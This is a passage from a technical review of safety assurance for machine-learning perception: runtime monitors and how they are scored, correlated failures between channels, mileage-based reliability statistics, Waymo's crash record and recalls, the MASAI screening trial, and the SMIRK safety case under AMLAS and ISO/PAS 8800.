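| Operational design domain (ODD) | Are position, speed and weather within the stated limits? | A wrong answer in permitted conditions |
| Input | Does the image resemble the training images? | A wrong answer on an ordinary-looking image |
| Internal activity | Do a layer's values lie in the range seen during correct answers? | A strange object with familiar features |
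| Output | Is the answer confident, plausible and consistent with earlier frames? | A confident mistake repeated in every frame |

Dario and colleagues argue that an input monitor should not use the network's internal values, because an alarm could then result from either an unusual image or the network processing a normal one incorrectly. By this definition, most of the detection scores described earlier, including energy and Mahalanobis distance, monitor the network rather than the input.

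Consistency checks assume that objects do not vanish from one frame to the next. If a detector reports a pedestrian in frames 1, 2 and 4, it probably missed one in frame 3. Similar checks look for a label that flips from "car" to "truck" or a box that suddenly changes shape. A tracker stores detected objects, so it can fill short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) models a driving system whose tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, the 14 missed frames last 1.4 seconds. Neither a tracker nor a consistency check helps with a car that the detector has never reported, because there is no earlier detection to compare with.

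### Measuring what a monitor adds

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for the effect of a monitor. In the simplest version, which treats every image separately, they are:

- safety gain, the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the answer
- residual hazard, the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer
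- availability cost, the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the answer.

Suppose a network is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. The safety gain is 6%, the residual hazard 4% and the availability cost 9%. The gain and the hazard always add up to the original error rate. A monitor that rejected everything would have no residual hazard, so it helps to compare each monitor with one that rejects the same number of images at random. Rejecting 150 images at random here would catch about 15 errors, while the monitor catches 60.

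Counting images doesn't show how many accidents a monitor prevents. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes evaluating a monitor by running the same simulated scenarios with and without it, and counting both the dangerous events it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

### Three tests of monitors for perception

Dario and colleagues tested their scheme on a detector that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. Their ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the limits of a normal approach. The input monitor measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and the variety of pixel values, and rejects images with extreme values. The internal monitor records the range of values in a late layer of the detector during correct detections, and rejects detections whose values fall outside that range. The test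 set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
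| Internal | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and internal | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, since together they remove about half of the hazard. But they also reject 41% of the images, and rejecting 41% at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%, compared with 9.7% for the monitors. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using the detector less often. The internal monitor was the most selective, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would. Comparing with random rejection is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject images outside the ODD even if the detector gets them right.

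The input monitor was more useful on disturbed images. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images and the input monitor rejected all of them, while the internal monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images. The internal monitor examines the values behind each detected box, so it probably has nothing to examine when the detector misses a runway completely. The input monitor also rejected 95% of the images with the heaviest fog, although the detector was right on 71% of them.

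Salvi and colleagues wanted a monitor whose reasons people can read. Their program used driving photographs to learn ten groups of conditions, such as a clear day on a city street with a certain contrast, and a rule for each group that predicts whether a car detector will miss something. Two groups predicted unreliable detection, so the researchers excluded them from the operational design domain (ODD). They then compared the monitor with others, including one that made random decisions, on new images within the remaining ODD.

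| Monitor | Safety gain, all misses | Availability cost, all misses | Safety gain, hazardous misses | Availability cost, hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Random | 20.2% | 23.6% | 0.15% | 43.1% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.48% | 76.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that the readable monitor improves safety more than other monitors do, but these figures do not support that. The monitor reduces availability only slightly because it hardly ever intervenes, and it caught none of the hazardous misses. There were only about ten such misses, so the comparison is weak in any case. The gain and the hazard should also add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals differ. Salvi and colleagues suggest that there was little left to gain within an ODD where the detector works reliably, but the detector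 still missed something in around 40% of the images there. The readable rules seem more useful for describing an ODD than for monitoring one.

A monitor does better when it learns from the detector's actual failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to predict whether a detector has missed a person anywhere in an image. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a large network trained on unlabelled pictures, and rejects the image if the two differ too much. When the threshold was set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all test images. With monitors that only looked for unfamiliar features, the figure was about 65%, practically no improvement.

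The result did not hold for unfamiliar images. In drawings, paintings, tattoos and photos taken in bad weather, the detector found 29.1% of people on average without the monitor and 34.2% with it. For bad weather alone, the figure rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its own results. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay caused by running a second large network on every image.

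### Correcting an estimate instead of rejecting it

Rejecting an image leaves the controller without information. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) presents a method that keeps the network's estimate but allows for its likely error. Before operation, the method records the network's estimate and the true state in many simulated situations, and uses these records to train a second network to predict the range of true states for each estimate. During operation, the controller acts on the most dangerous state in that range. If the camera network estimates a gap of 30 metres, and the true gap for such estimates has been between 18 and 34 metres, the car drives as if the gap were 18 metres.

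The experiment used a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With the camera networks, 45 runs ended in a collision or a lane departure, and the correction made 33 of these safe. It lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average, so the improvement did not come from driving very slowly.

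A theorem guarantees safety if the range always contains the true state. In the 12 runs that still failed, the true state fell outside the range at some point. Across the test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. As with the conformal methods described earlier, the limits may not hold in new conditions.

### Asking a large model what to do

A boat may need to keep away from a flag that means divers are below, even though the water around the flag looks empty. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, use a vision-language model for such cases. After an alarm, a program draws numbered paths on the camera image, all of them over open water. The model chooses one of the paths or keeps the boat where it is, and a remote operator can take over at any time. The model's choice is only needed until the operator is ready, which can take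 more than 20 seconds even in simplified trials.

The researchers tested models from 2025 on 40 harbour scenes with diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The best model chose a path that most human raters found acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always staying put and 50% for always taking the path furthest to the right. With so few scenes, the true differences could be much smaller.

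Delay limits where such a model can help. One of the quickest good models took 5.7 seconds to answer, and the slowest took 59 seconds and described the hazards only slightly better. In 5.7 seconds, a boat moving at one knot covers about 3 metres, but a car at 70 km/h covers 111 metres and would have to begin braking before the answer arrived.

The models also overlooked small but important things. Nearly two-thirds of their answers about diver flags were in the worst quarter of all answers, compared with 1.4% of their answers about fires, and they sometimes mistook a flag or a swimmer for a buoy. Newer models may see better, but a narrow question can still make them omit a hazard, as in the radiology cases described earlier. In another experiment by Shin, GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star pasted onto chest images when asked to count the ribs, but nearly always mentioned it when asked to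 describe everything. A model asked only to choose a path might similarly ignore a swimmer.

### When two channels fail together

A backup helps only if it works when the main channel fails. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both fail once in a million cases. If a fraction β of each channel's failures has a shared cause, the probability that both fail is

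βp + (1 − β)²p², with p = 1/1,000.

For β = 0.1, this is about one in 10,000. The second channel then makes the system 10 times safer instead of 1,000 times, and almost all the remaining risk comes from shared failures. Reducing each channel's other failures would hardly lower that risk.

Channels can fail together even if they share nothing except the road conditions. Suppose one scene in 100 is foggy, and each channel fails in 10% of foggy scenes and never otherwise. Each still fails once in 1,000 cases. But both fail in 1% of foggy scenes, again one case in 10,000, even though their failures in fog are independent. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) notes that researchers found this effect in ordinary software in the 1980s. Separately written versions of a program tended to fail together because some inputs were hard for all of them.

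Networks have more in common than separately written programs. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found that errors coincide especially often when networks use similar algorithms or share training data or a pretrained base. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports an attempt to train two networks to make different mistakes. At the best joint accuracy, almost one percentage point higher than with ordinary training, their failures had a correlation of about 0.5. Two channels with that correlation that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together about once in 2,000, so the second would only halve the risk. The networks' failures were more correlated on inputs where they were confident, and a confidence threshold lets those errors through.

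Using different types of sensors helps more, but they also share some weaknesses. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the programs that process radar and lidar data both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, so both can miss the same stopped car. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes calibration faults, which shift all of a sensor's measurements while the sensor appears to work normally, and software delays that corrupt sensor data before the system combines it.

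In simulations of several driving systems, *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that less advanced systems sometimes covered gaps in more advanced ones, so a weaker system can still be worth having as a backup. Engineers who combine two systems must decide what the car does when the systems disagree. If the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it misses only the obstacles that both miss, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one.

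### When the system cannot stop

The rover's backup can always stop the rover, and a boat can usually hold its position, but an aircraft on final approach can do neither. It can climb away without needing to see the runway and then try again, but each attempt uses fuel. If low sun or fog triggered the alarm, it may do so again on the next approach, and eventually the aircraft has to land.

False alarms therefore matter much more here. In the runway study, the input and internal monitors together rejected 27% of the images. An approach from three nautical miles at 140 knots takes about 75 seconds. If the images resembled the test set and arrived once a second, the monitors would reject about 20 of them. A system that abandoned the landing at the first rejection would almost never land. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

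A backup must be able to complete the landing, using radio guidance, satellite positioning or a pilot who can see the runway. Engineers also have to show that the backup seldom fails in the same conditions as the camera. A pilot's eyes are a poor backup in fog, because fog hides the runway from both the pilot and the camera.

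## Field records and how much operation a claim needs

Ordinary operation tests a network together with its monitors and backups, in conditions that engineers did not choose. Field records are therefore the most direct evidence about a whole system, but serious accidents are so rare that measuring their frequency takes a vast amount of driving. One fleet of driverless cars has now driven far enough to support claims about injuries, but not about deaths. Investigations of single failures trace what went wrong, which accident rates cannot show.

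### The rule of three

Suppose a car causes fatal accidents at a constant average rate of λ per mile, independently of one another. The probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). If the true rate were p or higher, this probability would be at most e^(−pn). Engineers can rule out such rates with 95% confidence once it falls to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

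Each death raises the required mileage, to about 435 million miles after the first and 578 million after the second. Measuring a modest improvement takes far more driving. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, showing it takes about 5 billion miles, the point at which the difference between the cars' 43 deaths and the 54 expected with human drivers becomes too large to attribute to chance.

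The most critical systems are allowed one dangerous failure per billion hours, so the rule requires three billion hours of operation, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 4,500 cars would have to drive day and night for 76 years to reach that total.

The rule also assumes that future miles resemble past ones, but miles in sunny Phoenix say little about a snowy city.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

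The rule of three leaves out everything engineers learned before the car went on the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) takes this knowledge into account by using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as the miles accumulate. Nobody can justify so many probabilities, and a convenient choice may make the result too optimistic. The conservative version needs only one or two statements that an assessor can defend, and it assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them.

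In the simplest case, an assessor is confident to a degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

The least favourable assumption is that the rate is either exactly ε or just above p. The table applies the formula to the human death rate, with ε set to a tenth of that rate.

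| Confidence before driving that the car is ten times safer than people | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is no worse |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

Strong evidence from proofs, tests and simulation can therefore remove the need for most of the driving, but an assessor who starts with even odds needs more miles than the rule of three requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make the amount of testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high. However, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the method's developers, warns that strong claims are still hard to prove and depend heavily on the initial confidence. The 90% in the first row therefore needs as much scrutiny as the mileage.

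Engineers have also looked for evidence in disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over, which are much more common than accidents. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth curves to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and suggested using the curves to plan tests. A follow-up paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), argues that extrapolating the trend cannot support a safety claim. The count may fall only because the routes have become easier or the drivers less quick to take over.

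### Why an update may restart the count

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that miles support a reliability claim only if the car drove them with the same version of the software, because an update, like any repair, can cause new errors.

Applied strictly, this rule makes it almost impossible to support claims about death rates for a fleet whose software changes often. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every month, each version collects about 17 million miles. If no deaths occur in those miles, they support only a claim that the rate is below 18 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 16 times the human rate.

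Most updates leave most of the system unchanged, so discarding all earlier miles is too strict. Conservative Bayesian inference can use the old version's record to raise the initial confidence in the new one, without counting the old miles in full. The size of the increase should depend on what changed and on the tests that compared the two versions.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases when it compares its cars with human drivers. It argues that researchers have long done the same for features such as automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics. Pooling shows whether the fleet has prevented injuries so far, but not whether the latest release is as safe as the average of its predecessors. Waymo relies on separate checks before each release for that.

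### The record of Waymo's fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The first three rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

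| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but the benchmark is so much higher that chance cannot explain the gap. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

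Most of the difficulty lies in the human benchmark. Waymo starts with police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, it also multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.5. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply this correction to the figures for airbags and serious injuries.

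The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, used a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' driverless and test cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. 22% of the crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

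The two studies agree well overall but not in every city. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

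The human baselines also differ in San Francisco. In Phoenix, the IIHS injury rate for human drivers, corrected for unreported crashes, matches Waymo's benchmark almost exactly. In San Francisco, the same calculation gives 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.7. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, and Waymo's gives more weight to the busy districts its cars serve, which probably explains most of the gap. Weighting by district is sensible, but with the lower figure, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%.

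### Criticism of the baseline and the data

Teoh and colleagues warn that a car can crash less often than people do and still not be safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that at least allows for the age of the vehicles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles of all ages, and 90% fewer than recent models driven by people.

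Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because nobody was in the Waymo in nearly half of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injuries did. Waymo's cars and the human drivers may also have used different kinds of roads. Streets with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes and 8% of the human drivers'. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because they had no mileage figures broken down by speed limit.

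Both studies depend on data from Waymo. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate crash rates. The IIHS researchers judged the crashes independently but had to use Waymo's mileage to calculate rates. They also found that companies had redacted part of nearly every crash description, and sometimes all of it. They recommend that the government collect mileage monthly, broken down by location and by whether a driver was present.

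### What the mileage supports

The record supports the claim that Waymo's cars, averaged over their software versions, have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets in these cities. Two different methods lead to that conclusion, and no plausible correction to the benchmark would reverse it. The record also supports the claim for serious injuries and deaths combined, with 3 crashes against a benchmark of 58. It does not support the claim for freeways, other companies or cities with snow. It also does not give an error rate for any network in the car, because lidar, radar, maps and remote staff also help prevent crashes.

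Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. Its 271 million miles are nearly the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure holds only if there are no deaths, applies to a single unchanging system, and uses a death rate for all American roads.

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers on the same kinds of street were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and a fleet with the same rate would have a one in three chance of having none in 50 million miles.

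### Two accidents that ended programmes

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

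Perception and prediction both failed, and so did the safeguards meant to catch their errors. When the software finally identified the danger, it suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to avoid false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The test driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

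In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a safe fallback, but in this case the car should have stayed still.

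Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. This is a strong argument against leaving the data entirely to operators. Teoh and colleagues note that the two accidents damaged public confidence and shut down both companies' driverless programmes.

### School buses, floods and closed lanes

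American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. According to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Texas officials counted at least 19 times in a few months that Waymo's cars passed such buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, then set off while its lights were still flashing. The cars had responded to the bus, so the fault lay mainly in the decision to move on.

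An incident in Austin in January 2026 had a different cause, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The human backup failed after the network's caution had worked. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which shows that the human baseline can be low.

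The problem continued after the update. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the new software. If Waymo tested the software before release, those tests did not reveal that the repair was incomplete.

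Two other recalls led Waymo to narrow the operational design domain (ODD) while it worked on the software. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed down but did not always stop. As a temporary measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. The other recall, also in 2026, concerned cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA lists a planned update to detect such zones, which suggests that the cars had not reliably recognised them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until the update was ready.

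The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 vehicles. A second recall covered cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Rivers doesn't give enough detail to tell whether those cars misread the gesture or recognised it and moved anyway.

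None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so none would appear in a table of injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeways. A fleet with an excellent crash record can still have a fault that regulators consider an imminent danger. Engineers need to count near misses separately, and they can do this much sooner than for injuries because near misses are far more common.

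### Randomised trials in medicine

Researchers who study driverless cars have to construct a benchmark for human driving and argue about whether it is fair. Medical researchers can avoid much of this by assigning patients at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. They also study outcomes frequent enough to be counted in a trial.

The largest such test of a network is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray examination. In the other group, a network gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The network also marked suspicious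 areas for the radiologists.

The main measure was interval cancer, a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| Result | With the network | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

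The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate with the new method was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the method passed narrowly. The difference, 82 interval cancers against 93, could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". A trial would need more than five times as many women to confirm a reduction of that size. The evidence is stronger that screening with the network found a larger share of cancers. Using the network also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

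The trial supports a claim about radiologists working with one version of one product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version, 1.7, with the newer 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but it was no better on interval cancers. A score of 10 brings in the second radiologist, so an update changes which women get two readers. The update probably helps, but the trial did not test it, and updates to cars raise the same problem.

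A network can also do well in the laboratory but have problems in a clinic. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020) observed nurses in eleven Thai clinics who used a Google network to screen for diabetic eye disease. The network rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to assess. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, and slow internet connections delayed the results.

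A safety engineer would want a monitor to reject blurred photographs, but the clinics had to refer those patients to a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a lost day of work for someone with healthy eyes. The burden on patients depended on the lighting, the connection and the distance to a hospital, none of which a test on stored photographs would include.

A later study in Thailand, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in the national screening programme. The network was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatens sight. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study measured the network's accuracy in real clinics without patients having to depend on it.

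## Worked safety cases, standards and what practitioners report

A new system has no field record, so its developers usually write a safety case to show that it is safe enough to start operating. Public safety cases for neural networks rely mainly on tests. Their weakest steps tend to be those that connect a test result to the safety of the whole vehicle.

### One branch of a safety case

A safety case is structured like a tree. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, narrower claims support it, and each branch ends in evidence. The table shows one branch for SMIRK, the pedestrian detector described earlier, using the requirements and test results that Borg and colleagues published.

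| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within 50 metres, the detector and its checks miss at most 7% of pedestrians |
| Argument | Independent testers used new simulated images that cover the operational design domain (ODD), so the miss rate in use should be similar |
| Evidence | The system missed the pedestrian in 3.2% of 92,592 images |
| Assumption | A miss rate of 7% per image is low enough for the car to be safe |
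| Doubt | The average may hide a group of pedestrians whom the system often misses |

SMIRK uses an autoencoder to check for unfamiliar images, but this check also discards some correct detections. In tests, adding it raised the number of missed detections from 74 to 87 for a woman in business clothes, and from 54 to 2,600 for a male construction worker.

All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. The worker appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so the system missed him in roughly 9% of them, above the 7% limit. The training images contained no construction workers, and his clothes probably made him look unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues examined groups separately and concluded that the system met the requirements even for children, the group they considered most difficult. Their log of known errors covers children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the worker.

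An engineer could respond by training the check on more kinds of clothing or by excluding roadworks from the ODD. They could also argue that single misses are harmless because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. SMIRK's requirement for repeated misses is that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the system must miss the pedestrian no more than once. With the check switched on, it missed the pedestrian at least twice in 2.3% of sequences, so it fails the requirement as written. The published results list this as a pass because they use a limit of 3% instead of 1%.

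### The AMLAS method

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

| Stage | What engineers do | SMIRK's version |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide what the component must do for the system to be safe | Recognise pedestrians on a collision course and nothing else |
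| Requirements | Turn this into measurable limits | Limits on misses, false detections, position errors and running time |
| Data | Specify, collect and check separate data for training, internal tests and final verification | 4,928 scripted scenes with pedestrians and 100 with other objects |
| Learning | Train and choose a network, and record the reasons | A YOLO detector chosen by a single accuracy score |
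| Verification | Test the network, or prove properties of it, independently of its developers | Tests on 208,884 new images |
| Deployment | Test the component inside the whole system | Simulated drives |

Each stage has an argument pattern, a template that engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence. If a test fails, they may have to go back and collect more data or even change the requirements. For SMIRK, the process produced 34 documents, datasets and other items, even though the system's ODD is very narrow.

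The top claim in AMLAS is that, in the stated conditions, the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it. This is narrower than claiming that the car is safe. AMLAS assumes that those requirements are correct, and they must be justified in the safety case for the whole vehicle. An AMLAS argument can therefore be sound even if the limits set in the requirements are much too lax.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing the acceptable risk on an existing system, on standards, or on the views of experts and users. They add that a backup or a human supervisor can lower the performance required of the network. SMIRK's developers took their 93% accuracy limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and used earlier research to set their limits for misses and false detections. They checked the 93% limit in a feasibility study and simulated drives, but they don't justify any of these limits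 with a target accident rate.

### What SMIRK's tests left open

Within 80 metres, the detector alone exceeded its 0.1% limit on false detections, with rates of 0.42% in the internal tests and 0.21% in the final ones. After the developers added the autoencoder as a check, the rates fell to 0.012% and 0.015%. The safety case therefore depends on the autoencoder, which also discards the construction worker.

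The percentages also look small because about 97% of the images show a pedestrian. In the internal tests, around 4,100 images within 80 metres showed no pedestrian, and the detector alone wrongly reported a pedestrian in about a tenth of them. The check rejected all these errors, but it only had to reject simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The tests contained no deer, bushes or road signs because nobody had scripted them into the simulator. Borg and colleagues name this lack of variety as a particular weakness of simulated data.

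The check has other gaps. It could not reliably tell shapes from pedestrians at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They had first applied it to the whole image, where it worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog but hardly responded to a single strange object. The final version examines only the area around the detected object. It is better at rejecting cones, but the published tests do not show whether it would detect fog.

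In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had hardly slowed when it hit him. In the other, braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. The detector worked correctly both times, but there was too little time to stop. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with other objects, even when the developers repeated them with small random changes.

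The system still missed 226 of 1,031 partly hidden pedestrians in the final image tests. The simulated radar is also simple. Every pedestrian has the same signature, and so does every other object. The safety case doesn't cover deliberate attacks or real cameras, and it comes with a warning not to use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the car industry's main specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, works through part of the specification using the example of a network that detects stop signs. Hawkins also led the work on AMLAS, whose process is very similar to the one in ISO/PAS 8800.

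Unlike SMIRK's developers, Hawkins starts from a vehicle-level target, a maximum number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, though the example doesn't give the number. Engineers derive the network's requirements from this target, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It may report a nonexistent sign in at most 1% of frames. That could still mean hundreds of false detections an hour, so other parts of the car have to filter them out.

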